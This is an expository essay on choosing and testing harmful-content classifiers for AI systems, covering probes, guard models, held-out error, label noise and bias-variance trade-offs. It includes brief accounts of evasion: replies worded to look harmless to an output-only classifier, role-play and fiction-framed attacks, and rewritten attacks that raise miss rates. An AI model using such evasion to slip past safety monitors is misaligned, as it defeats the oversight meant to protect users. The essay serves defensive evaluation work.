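# Choosing and testing harmful-content classifiers when attackers adapt

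## How a safety classifier is trained, chosen and tested

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that scores messages going into or coming out of an AI system for harmfulness. It runs alongside the main model and outputs only a judgement, which the developer's software can use to block a reply, cut one off halfway or send the case to a slower check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm made with the chip maker NVIDIA, separates input guards, which read the prompt before the main model does, from output guards, which read the reply. Output guards exist because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. Some classifiers read the prompt and reply together.

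Developers usually train many versions of a safety classifier, test each on labelled examples kept out of training, and deploy the version that makes the fewest mistakes. This is an ordinary statistical procedure with well-understood weaknesses. The unusual complication here is that some of the people whose messages the system classifies want it to fail.

### Three forms of classifier

A fine-tuned language model is usually the type of classifier that takes the most computing power to run, because a second language model has to process every message it checks. A developer takes an existing model and continues its training on labelled examples until it gives a harmfulness score instead of a conversational reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had it read each exchange while the main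 model was still writing the reply.

A probe avoids most of that computation by reusing work the main model has already done. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build the simplest kind of probe by picking a layer, recording the activations for each input, and training an ordinary linear classifier on them.

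A linear probe scores a text by averaging w · x_j over its tokens and adding a constant, where x_j is the list of activations at token j and w is a learned list of weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a pass through a small separate model.

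It is harder to tell what a probe has learned. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on changes as simple as negation. Such a probe may have learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data, and a probe for harmfulness can fail in the same way.

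Instead of training a classifier, a developer can prompt a general-purpose model with the message and a description of what to look for, then have software read its verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, compared three prompted Gemini models with thirteen probes. On the study's weighted measure of error, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, the probe selected for further work 2.64%, and the simplest linear probe 6.18%. The uncertainty is too large to conclude much from the gap between the first two figures.

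In practice, developers combine these forms. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two. Each combination adds settings to choose, such as which layers to read, when to escalate and how much weight to give each score, so the number of candidates grows quickly.

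### Where the examples come from

The first source of harmful examples is red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to get harmful content out of a system. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) built an early and well-documented collection by having 324 US crowdworkers try to make AI assistants behave badly in conversation. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers judge for themselves. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, so even a data set with tens of thousands of attacks can reflect the habits of a few dozen people.

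Developers also train classifiers on synthetic attacks written by language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training examples for Anthropic's classifiers from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build a benchmark. They extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents, had models write text that broke a given rule, and then had the text rewritten on the same topic with a harmless intent.

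If every harmful example comes from a red-teamer and every harmless one from everyday chat, a classifier can do well by telling the two sources apart, without learning much about harm. Ordinary messages are still necessary because most traffic is ordinary, but they are easy to classify. Kramár and colleagues added what they call hard negatives, which are benign security questions that superficially resemble attacks. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the short hard negatives, compared with 0.3% of the ordinary short prompts.

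### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers give each input a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system flags the input. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through (many papers report its complement, recall, the share caught). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. As the developer lowers the threshold, the miss rate falls or stays the same, while the false-positive rate rises or stays the same.

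How much hangs on that setting is visible in a comparison of 14 open guard models by Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Miss rates on their 79,331 samples ran from 16% to 84%. The model with the lowest, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, has three possible verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. Their figures imply that the model then flagged about 46% of the harmless samples as well. When they counted "controversial" as safe, the miss rate rose to 53%, the implied false-positive rate fell to about 7%, and the model dropped from first place to tenth. Nothing had changed in the model or the data. (All the harmless samples came from a single collection, which an automated toxicity score had divided into safe and unsafe at its midpoint, so many of them were presumably borderline. The same model might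 flag far less of an ordinary day's chat.)

A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows both by plotting the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly picked harmful input scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

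AUC is convenient for comparing candidates because it doesn't require choosing a threshold first. *Probing and Steering*, for example, uses it to choose the layer that a probe reads. But the classifier with the higher AUC can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose classifier A scores 90% of harmful messages above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below every harmless one. Its AUC is 0.90. Classifier B scores every harmful message above 95% of the harmless ones but below the other 5%, so its AUC is 0.95. A developer who can tolerate false positives on only 1% of harmless messages would miss 10% of harmful messages with A and all of them with B.

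Real limits are often stricter than 1%. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. At that setting, only the far left edge of the curve matters. Some commercial guardrails return a verdict but no score, so evaluators cannot draw a curve for them. Kang and colleagues tested several such services and therefore had to work with verdicts alone.

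### Choosing a classifier and assessing it

The standard practice is to split the labelled data into three sets. Developers fit the classifier's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare candidates, including different thresholds, and pick the best. They use the test set to estimate the chosen candidate's error on new data. The online textbook chapter *Model Assessment and Selection* treats the last two steps as separate goals, which it calls model selection and model assessment.

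The distinction sounds pedantic until one asks what makes a test set a test set. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the rule: once an estimate affects which model a developer picks, the data behind it are validation data, and the estimate leans towards optimism. The label on the file is irrelevant. (Writers are not consistent about the names either, as course slides from UMass warn.)

Kramár and colleagues followed the rule when they trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test data. They were less strict with their combined classifiers, for which they varied the thresholds directly on the test data and plotted the results. They argued that this was unproblematic because they were varying only one parameter. Cunningham and colleagues likewise tuned the relative weight of two classifiers on the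 test set. Strictly, both are therefore validation results, though the effect is probably small in both cases. For the best pair in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, weighting the two classifiers equally did almost as well.

### How next month's messages can differ

If a developer uses separate data for training, choosing and testing a classifier, the test error is a fair estimate of the error on fresh messages from the same source as the test data. But next month's messages come from a different source. Any such difference is called distribution shift, and it has several causes that need different remedies.

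Ordinary drift happens when people change how they use a system, and it can make a classifier less accurate even if nobody is attacking it. For example, people may paste in longer documents, switch languages, or arrive through a new product. In the Gemini study, the simplest linear probe, trained only on shorter inputs, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. The probe averaged over all tokens, which diluted the signal in long prompts. Drift also affects harmless messages, where it causes false positives.

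Attackers can also develop new attacks without this particular classifier in mind. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a detector performs if it isn't retrained as attacks on chatbots change. They trained it on the first month of a data set that runs from February to December 2023, and over the following nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Those attacks are now old, and Piet and colleagues simulated part of the timeline by sampling attacks for each day in proportion to users' votes on an archived website. But the set-up isolates the effect of such attacks, because they assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to get around it.

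An attacker who sees which messages get through can keep what works and change the rest, which produces adversarial shift. Future messages then depend on which candidate classifier the developer deploys, whereas with drift or attacks aimed elsewhere, every candidate would face the same messages. Two candidates with the same validation error may have quite different weak points, and attackers will look for those of the one in use. Validation examples written before that classifier existed cannot include the results of that search.

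The Gemini study includes a test set called "adaptive red teaming", for which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack in a single pass, without feedback from the probe under test. Despite its name, this is a static test with new attacks, in the terms used here. Kramár and colleagues had first tried revising attacks over several rounds, but found that method not significantly better. The probe they selected missed 42% of the single-pass rewrites, compared with 9% of the short originals. The 42% figure doesn't measure how the probe would perform against an attacker who could see its decisions.

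### A running example

The later arguments will use a hypothetical developer who has 4,000 harmful exchanges, 100 written by each of 40 red-teamers, and 4,000 harmless ones. The equal shares are a simplification, since the crowdworkers of 2022 contributed unequal amounts. The developer randomly assigns 80% of each group to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. That leaves 3,200 exchanges of each kind to train classifiers, 400 to choose one and 400 to test it. On average, 80 of each red-teamer's exchanges go to training, 10 to validation and 10 to testing.

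The developer then trains 50 candidate configurations, a modest number compared with the 100 starting points per probe type in the Gemini study. The candidates may differ in form, in the layer a probe reads, in the mix of training data or only in the random starting point. For each one, the developer counts how many of the 400 harmful validation exchanges the candidate misses and how many of the 400 harmless ones it flags. A single exchange changes either rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The developer chooses the candidate with the lowest validation error, measures it once on the test data and puts it into service, where people begin to send it messages that no one in the project has seen. How well does the chosen candidate's held-out error predict its error next month?

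## Why training error is too low

The developer in the running example keeps 1,600 of the 8,000 exchanges out of training, even though a classifier trained on all of them would probably be slightly better. This is worthwhile because a classifier nearly always has a lower error rate on its training examples than on new ones. *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) defines the optimism of a fitted model as its true error rate (its probability of misclassifying a new case) minus its error rate on the training set.

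Training error can be far lower than the error on new cases. In one simulation, Efron repeatedly fitted a linear classifier to 14 cases with five measurements each. On average the classifier got 7.2% of its training cases wrong and 25.0% of new ones. With 20 cases instead of 14, the average gap shrank from 17.8 to 12.0 percentage points. This gap, called optimism, varies from one training set to the next, so the theory deals mostly with its average over training sets, called expected optimism.

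### How a label pulls its own prediction

For squared error, expected optimism has an exact formula with a short derivation. Each of the n training messages has a label y_i, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and a score ŷ_i from the fitted model. Suppose a second group of labellers gives each of the same messages a new label y_i′. The new labels follow the same probabilities as the old ones but are independent of them.

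The training error on message i is (y_i − ŷ_i)², and the error on the new label is (y_i′ − ŷ_i)². Expand both squares and subtract the first from the second. On average y_i² and y_i′² are equal, and ŷ_i² occurs in both expressions, so these terms cancel. What remains is 2E[y_i ŷ_i] − 2E[y_i′ ŷ_i], where E stands for the average over possible labellings. Since the new label is independent of the score, the second term equals 2E[y_i]E[ŷ_i], and the difference is by definition twice the covariance of y_i and ŷ_i. Averaging over all messages gives

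expected optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y_1, ŷ_1) + Cov(y_2, ŷ_2) + … + Cov(y_n, ŷ_n)].

Each covariance measures how closely a message's score follows its own label. Suppose a labeller had marked message 17 harmless instead of harmful, and the developer had retrained the classifier. The more the score for message 17 would drop, the more that message adds to the optimism, which is the amount by which training error makes the model look better than it is.

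For a linear probe fitted by least squares, each fitted score is a weighted sum of all n labels. The covariance of a label with its own score is σ² times the label's weight in that score, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Over the whole training set, these weights add up to d, the number of coefficients in the probe. The covariances therefore add up to dσ², and the expected optimism is 2dσ²/n.

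Suppose the developer fits a probe with d = 200 to the 6,400 training exchanges, and σ² = 0.09, the variance of a 0-or-1 label when nine in ten labellers would give the same verdict. The expected optimism is 2 × 200 × 0.09 / 6,400, or about 0.0056. If a linear function is the right model, the average squared error is about 0.087 on the training labels and 0.093 on fresh ones, a difference hardly worth correcting.

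A probe that reads 3,000 activations has an expected optimism of 0.084. Its training error falls to 0.048, but its error on fresh labels rises to 0.132.

### Cp, AIC and effective degrees of freedom

A developer who knows the expected optimism can correct the training error by adding the optimism to it. For least squares, this gives Mallows' Cp (1973), which Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write as the average squared training error plus 2dσ²/n. The developer must know or estimate σ².

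Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from the same year, applies a similar correction to models fitted by maximum likelihood, such as logistic regression. It measures error by the deviance, which for 0-or-1 labels is −2 times the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. (This is twice the cross-entropy loss that developers usually train neural classifiers with.) *Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (Holbrook, Lumley and Gillen, 2017) gives the expected optimism as approximately 2d/n for a correctly specified model with d coefficients and n training examples. For a logistic probe with 200 coefficients and 6,400 examples, the correction adds about 0.06 to the average deviance.

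If the developer penalises large weights during fitting, counting coefficients overstates a probe's flexibility, because the penalty reduces each label's effect on its own prediction. The covariances account for this. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, follow Efron in defining a model's degrees of freedom as the sum of the covariances divided by σ². Ordinary least squares has d degrees of freedom. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, has fewer. For the lasso, which sets some weights to exactly zero, the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero weights when the noise is normally distributed. In each case, expected optimism is 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom. If the developer also chooses the penalty with the lowest corrected error, that error is again too low as an estimate for the chosen model. Tibshirani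 and Rosset study this bias in *Excess Optimism*.

### From squared error to classification errors

A developer usually cares more about wrong decisions than squared distances. *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) extends the covariance formula to a family of losses for 0-or-1 labels, including the count of mistakes and the deviance. Expected optimism is still 2/n times a sum of covariances, but the quantity paired with the label depends on the loss. For the count of mistakes, it is the classifier's decision to flag or not. For the deviance, it is the logarithm of the predicted odds of harm. The area under the ROC curve falls outside this family because it compares pairs of examples.

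Let π be the probability that a labeller marks a given message harmful. When the classifier makes a yes-or-no decision, the covariance for that message is π(1 − π) times the difference between the probability that the trained classifier flags the message if its training label is "harmful" and the probability that it does so if the label is "harmless".

According to the course notes for NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, the shortcut 2dσ²/n does not hold in general when error is a count of mistakes. In Efron's approximation for logistic regression, a message adds substantially to the gap between training and test error only if its score is close enough to the threshold for one label to change the decision. The size of the gap therefore doesn't depend on the number of coefficients alone.

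Efron's example was 100 field-goal attempts by an American football player. A logistic regression with two coefficients predicted success from distance. It got 31 kicks wrong, and the estimated optimism was only 1.2 percentage points. When he fitted the same model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

Even a good estimate of expected optimism is a poor guide to the optimism of the particular model a developer has trained. Efron simulated 100 training sets of 20 cases each. The training error was too low in 80% of them and the corrected error was too low in 54%, so the correction removed most of the bias. But the estimated optimism tended to be smallest where the actual optimism was largest (correlation −0.84).

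### New labels or new messages

The derivation above assumed new labels for the same messages, so it shows only how well the classifier would agree with a second round of labelling. The developer wants to know how well the classifier will work on next month's messages. Most of these will not be in the training set, though some will be attacks copied word for word from it.

Rosset and Tibshirani call these the Fixed-X and Random-X settings, where X stands for the inputs. They proved that for least squares, the expected error at new inputs is never lower than at the training inputs, and they split the increase into two parts. The first is extra variance, because the fitted scores are less stable at inputs that were not in the training data. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, this part equals (σ²d/n) × (d + 1)/(n − d − 1). It is about 0.0001 for the probe with 200 coefficients and 0.037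 for the one with 3,000. For the larger probe, this raises the expected error from 0.132 to 0.169 if a linear function is the right model.

The second part is extra bias, which arises when the true relation between activations and harm is not linear. A straight line fitted to a curve may be close to it at the training points but far from it elsewhere. Cp does not include this extra bias. In simulations with 100 cases and 50 variables, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the extra bias at new inputs exceeded the bias at the training inputs whenever the true relation was nonlinear. The normal-distribution formula also underestimated the extra variance when the inputs had long tails, as a language model's activations may.

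Efron knew about the difference in 1986 and still leaned towards the error at the training inputs when the aim is to compare models, because it is much easier to estimate. That is a reasonable trade in a designed experiment, where the inputs will recur. It is much less attractive for text, particularly with thousands of activations and only a few thousand labelled messages. (Random-X error isn't always the higher of the two, incidentally. Rosset and Tibshirani found that it can be lower for ridge regression with a heavy penalty.)

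### When training error is zero

A fine-tuned language model usually has far more adjustable weights than the developer has labelled examples. If it trains long enough, it may reproduce every label in the training set. Its training error is then zero, so its optimism equals its test error. To correct for that optimism, the developer would already have to know the test error.

The covariance formula cannot usefully correct the training error of a classifier that has memorised its labels. If every score equals its label, each covariance is σ², the degrees of freedom equal n, and expected optimism is 2σ² whatever the model has learned. With σ² = 0.09, expected optimism is 0.18. Two independent rounds of labelling would disagree about the same messages at this rate (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the corrected error measures only how often labellers disagree and would be the same for any classifier that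 had memorised the labels.

Luan and colleagues point out that Cp and AIC cannot distinguish between linear models that fit the training data perfectly, even though those models' errors on new inputs differ greatly. In an example with 20 cases and up to 100 variables, the error on new inputs peaks near the point where the model first has enough variables to fit every case, then falls as more variables are added, a pattern known as double descent. They propose a different measure of degrees of freedom, based on how strongly the training labels influence predictions at new inputs. This measure does distinguish between the models, but its derivation assumes a linear procedure, which a fine-tuned language model is not.

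### What cross-validation estimates

Held-out data avoid the problem without any formula. The label of a held-out exchange is not used in training, so it cannot shift the classifier's score towards itself. However, the developer cannot train on that exchange.

Cross-validation reduces this problem by using every example for both training and testing, in separate runs. The developer could divide the 6,400 training exchanges into ten parts of 640, train on nine parts, count the mistakes on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested once. The ten training runs per candidate take little compute for a probe but a lot for a fine-tuned model. The average error usually slightly overestimates the error of a classifier trained on all 6,400 exchanges, because each run trains on only 5,760.

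Cross-validation estimates vary a good deal in small samples. In one of Efron's 1983 simulations, with 14 cases and two measurements each, the true optimism (the amount by which training error falls below true error) averaged 0.096. Cross-validation estimated it at 0.091 on average, but the standard deviation of its estimates was 0.073.

Cross-validation gives a poor estimate of the error of the final classifier, the one trained on all the data. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) describes a simulation based on 200 transplant patients, with 17 predictors (counting the constant) of whether a patient would develop anaemia. Across 100 simulated sets of outcomes, the cross-validated error was about right on average, but it tended to be lower in the data sets where the fitted model's true error was higher.

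*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) shows that in linear regression with least squares and normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. A developer could discard the cross-validation result, have the same messages labelled again, cross-validate with the new labels, and learn just as much about the original model. Cross-validation instead estimates the average error of models trained in the same way on other training sets of the same size. The paper proves the same for Cp.

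How much this matters depends on the model's number of coefficients per example. If the number of coefficients stays fixed while the data grow, the difference soon becomes smaller than the sampling error. The proof covers only linear models, so it applies to fine-tuned language models only by analogy.

A single held-out set is simpler to interpret if the developer deploys exactly the model that was tested, because the held-out error then estimates that model's error. If the developer retrains on all 8,000 exchanges before deployment, the held-out error describes the training procedure, and the retrained model may be somewhat better or worse. Bates and colleagues do not consider this extra variation a practical worry.

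The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation can be too narrow because the standard calculation treats the errors on different examples as independent. The errors are correlated because each example is used to train models that are tested on other examples. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

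With either method, the lowest error among 50 candidates is still too low, for much the same reason as a training error.

### Mislabelled attacks

Red-team data contain wrong labels. People disagree about what is harmful, and the crowdworkers Ganguli and colleagues recruited in 2022 had no fixed definition of harm. A flexible classifier can memorise the wrong labels.

Suppose that each of the 6,400 labels in the training set has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, so that about 320 are. One classifier memorises the training set and reproduces every label. Another classifies every message correctly and therefore disagrees with the wrong labels. The memorising classifier has the lower training error, at 0% compared with about 5%.

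Efron's formula for yes-or-no decisions reverses the ranking by training error. The memorising classifier's decision always follows the label, so the difference between the two flagging probabilities is 1, and its expected optimism is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The accurate classifier's decisions do not depend on the labels, so its expected optimism is zero. If the same items were labelled again with the same error rate, the memorising classifier would disagree with the new labels 9.5% of the time and the accurate one 5%.

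This calculation covers only the messages in the training set. A memorised mistake may not affect how the classifier handles many new messages. Luan and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a neural network that fitted its training labels perfectly still did reasonably well on new data, even after the researchers had added considerable label noise. Memorised mistakes may do more damage when the messages are attacks, because attackers reuse templates. If a labeller has marked one successful attack as harmless, the classifier may learn to let through other messages built on the same template.

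Random mistakes in the held-out labels also distort the measurement. If about 5% of the 400 validation exchanges labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss about 20 of them. A developer who prefers a candidate that flags those 20 is rewarding it for false positives.

Cross-validation can help find labelling errors. The developer can list the training examples whose labels disagree with the predictions of models that never trained on them, and have someone reread those examples. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* notes that even discarding inconvenient training points doesn't invalidate an honest validation set. Discarding validation points for the same reason would invalidate it. This procedure also won't catch a mistake that the labellers make consistently. If they label every request framed as fiction as harmless, the same error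 appears in the training and held-out data, and a classifier that learns it is scored as correct on those requests.

### The assumption behind the corrections

All these methods assume that fresh data come from the same distribution as the data at hand. Efron states this assumption at the start of his 1983 paper, where he treats the training cases and the future case as independent draws from one unknown distribution. Cp and AIC make the stronger assumption that the fresh data have the same inputs as the training data. Held-out data and cross-validation allow for new inputs, but the developer takes those inputs from the same set of red-team attacks.

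Statisticians can relax the assumption if they know how the sample differs from the population. Holbrook and colleagues did so for health surveys that deliberately include more people from some groups than from others. They divided each person's corrected error by the probability that the survey would include that person, so that people from under-represented groups counted for more. The method works because the survey's designers set those probabilities.

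Such weighting can change the estimated error rate substantially. Suppose role-play attacks make up 10% of a developer's harmful examples and the classifier misses 20% of them, compared with 2% of other attacks. The overall miss rate is 3.8%. If role-play attacks make up half of next month's harmful messages, the miss rate will be 11%. The developer could have calculated this by giving the two groups equal weight, but they don't know next month's proportions in advance. Weighting also can't account for attack methods that nobody has invented yet, because the sample contains no examples of them.

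## Bias and variance in a classifier trained on attacks

Two classifiers can have the same held-out error for different reasons. One may be too simple to recognise a certain disguise, and would miss it whichever examples the developer had collected. The other may be able to recognise the disguise but be so sensitive to its training data that a different batch of red-team exchanges would have changed its classification. Statisticians call error that persists across training sets bias, and error that depends on the particular training set variance. They need different remedies, and reducing one often increases the other.

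### Three parts of the squared error

Consider a single new message. As before, π is the probability that a labeller marks it harmful, and its label y is 1 or 0. The trained classifier gives it a score s. Now imagine that the developer repeats the whole project many times, each time with a new training set of the same size from the same source. The score would vary around some average m, and the error in any one repetition splits into three pieces:

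y − s = (y − π) + (π − m) + (m − s).

Square both sides and average over labels and training sets. The pieces y − π and m − s each average zero, π − m is a constant, and the label of a new message is independent of the training data. All the cross-products therefore average zero, which leaves

average squared error = π(1 − π) + (π − m)² + Var(s).

These terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, starts from the same formula and describes a trade-off between the last two. A classifier has to be sensitive to its training data to learn anything, and more sensitivity usually lowers bias but raises variance.

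Noise is the disagreement that remains among labellers. No classifier can remove it, but its amount depends on what the classifier reads. Anthropic's earlier safeguards included a classifier that read replies without the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past it by having the main model word its replies so that they looked harmless on their own. An innocent reply and a disguised one can be identical to a classifier that sees only the reply, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart. The replacement reads the prompt and the reply together, which turns part of the noise into a pattern that a classifier can learn.

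### Why yes-or-no decisions behave differently

Suppose one message makes a request plainly and another disguises the same request, and labellers would mark each harmful nine times in ten. Across training sets, the classifier's score averages 0.7 for the plain message and 0.3 for the disguised one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. Both messages then have noise of 0.09 and variance of 0.04. The squared bias is 0.04 for the plain message and 0.36 for the disguised one, so their expected squared errors are 0.17 and 0.49.

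If the developer halves the standard deviation without changing the average scores, the variance falls to 0.01 and both squared errors fall by 0.03. But a guardrail that blocks messages acts only on whether the score is above the threshold, which is 0.5 in this example. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, halving their spread makes the classifier much better on the plain message and worse on the disguised one.

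| Message | Average score | Standard deviation | Squared error | Chance of a miss | Chance of disagreeing with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 16% | 23% |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2% | 12% |
| Disguised | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 84% | 77% |
| Disguised | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 98% | 88% |

The last column comes from a formula in Friedman's paper. The best possible decision disagrees with a label at the rate min(π, 1 − π), here 0.1. Making the opposite decision adds |2π − 1|, here 0.8, so the total error rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × the chance of a miss. That chance depends on how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the threshold. Friedman's formula does not include the distance between the average score and π, which is the bias in the squared-error formula.

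In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos (2000) reaches the same numbers by defining bias and variance directly for decisions. His "main prediction" is the verdict that most of the imagined training sets would produce. Bias is 0 if that verdict is the best one and 1 otherwise, and variance is the share of training sets that produce the minority verdict. With the wider spread of scores, the variance is 0.16 for both messages. The plain message has a bias of 0, so its chance of a miss is 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The disguised message has a bias of 1, so its chance of a miss is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Variance adds to the error when the majority verdict is right and subtracts from it when that verdict is wrong, because classifiers that depart from a wrong verdict catch the attack.

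Several other statisticians proposed decompositions for classification in the 1990s, which differ mostly in how they define bias and variance. Friedman's and Domingos's decompositions, for example, give the same probability of error for the two messages above. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), none is as simple and satisfactory as the one for squared error.

Friedman concluded that more accurate probabilities don't necessarily lead to better decisions and can lead to worse ones. A crude method may give every harmful message a score around 0.6 when it should be 0.95, but it still flags all of them as long as the scores hardly vary. This helps explain why simple methods such as naive Bayes, whose probability estimates are often poor, can compete with more sophisticated ones.

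Bias in this sense also depends on the threshold. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false positive, the threshold that minimizes average harm is 0.1. The disguised message's average score of 0.3 is then above the threshold, so reducing variance helps the classifier catch it more consistently. Developers who can tolerate very few false positives have to raise the threshold. More attacks then have average scores below it, and a more stable classifier misses those attacks more consistently.

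### Flexibility and regularisation

A developer can add flexibility by using a larger model or by letting a probe read more layers, and can reduce it by penalising large weights (regularisation). Ideally, the developer would measure bias and variance for each setting. Domingos estimated them by drawing 100 resampled training sets from each of 30 public data sets, training a classifier on each resampled set and comparing the classifiers' predictions on the same test examples. This takes little compute for a probe, but a fine-tuned language model would need 100 training runs for each setting.

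Regularisation can change bias and variance less than the theory suggests. When Domingos varied how heavily an algorithm pruned its decision trees, which is a form of regularisation, bias and variance barely changed on most data sets. Bias and error rose sharply only at the extreme setting, where pruning removed the whole tree.

Two results for the Anthropic probe suggest that bias was a larger problem than variance. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it read every layer of the main model, and more when it read fewer layers. Cunningham and colleagues also trained it on only about a quarter of their exchanges, because using more did not improve it. If variance had been the main source of error, more examples should have helped, and the extra weights needed to read more layers might have hurt. But the extra examples came from the same source as the others, so examples of a different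 kind might still have helped.

The same probe illustrates too little and too much smoothing. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one token with a freakishly high score would not condemn a whole reply. Performance improved as they lengthened the window to about 16 tokens and deteriorated beyond that. A very long window presumably dilutes the signal, as averaging over all tokens did in the Gemini study. (The averaging here is over tokens rather than training sets, but the trade-off has the same shape.)

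### More examples or more kinds of attack

More red-team data usually reduces variance, but where it does so depends on what the new examples contain. In a simplified probe, for example, a message's score is a base score of 0.2 plus a weight for its attack family. The developer fits each weight by least squares with a penalty of 20 times the squared weight. If labellers mark nine in ten of a family's messages harmful and the training set contains n messages from that family, the family's score averages 0.2 + 0.7 × n/(n + 20) across training sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √n/(n + 20).

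With 80 examples, the number one red-teamer contributes to training in the running example, the average score is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.027. With 800, the average rises to 0.88 and the standard deviation falls to 0.010. An attack family absent from the training set keeps the base score of 0.2, whether the developer has 3,200 attacks from other families or 32,000, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses it every time. The squared bias for that family is 0.49 and the variance is zero.

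Real classifiers do not keep attack families this separate. Two families may share vocabulary or the same underlying request, so training on one can raise the classifier's scores for the other. A varied training set may therefore also help with attacks outside it. But extra examples of familiar attacks can teach a classifier to rely on their peculiarities, which would not help it detect unfamiliar attacks and might lower their scores.

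Whether a gap in the training data counts as bias or variance depends on which parts of the data collection the developer imagines repeating. Suppose that one in fifty potential red-teamers would think of a particular method. A random group of 40 then has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including nobody who would. If the developer recruits a new group each time, the classifier's score on that method varies widely, and the gap shows up as variance. If the same 40 people write new exchanges each time, the gap remains and counts as bias. Recruiting another 40 people would cut the chance of a gap to 20%, while asking the original 40 for twice as many exchanges would leave it at 45% unless some of them changed their habits.

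### Model size and double descent

In the textbook account, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model becomes more flexible, first falling as bias falls and then rising as variance rises. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and fewer coefficients (d) than training examples (n), the variance is σ²d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance. This is the sum of the variance at the training inputs and the extra variance that Rosset and Tibshirani derived for new inputs, and it grows without limit as d approaches n. With 6,400 training exchanges and σ² = 0.09, the variance is 0.003 for 200 coefficients, 0.079 for 3,000 and 1.35 for 6,000.

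Once the probe has more coefficients than training examples, adding more reduces the variance. Many different sets of weights then reproduce every label, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the variance of that solution is σ²n/(d − n − 1), which is 1.44 with 6,800 coefficients, 0.09 with 12,800 and 0.01 with 64,000. Near the peak, hardly any combination of weights fits the noise in the labels, and those that do include very large weights. With many more coefficients, the probe can fit the same noise through small adjustments to many weights, which disturb new predictions much less.

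This second fall in the error is the double descent that Luan and colleagues found in their example with 20 cases. The total error may not fall as far as the variance, because the smallest-weights solution is also biased when there are more coefficients than examples and the data cannot determine all the weights. Whether a very large model is better than the best small one depends on how useful the extra inputs are. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak in the error and can remove it.

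The U-shaped curve is still a good guide when a model has far fewer coefficients than training examples. But because of double descent, we can't infer that a model has high variance just because it has many weights. A language model with billions of weights, fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled exchanges, is far beyond the peak, and it starts from weights that already encode a good deal about language. We therefore can't tell from its size alone whether it will generalise badly.

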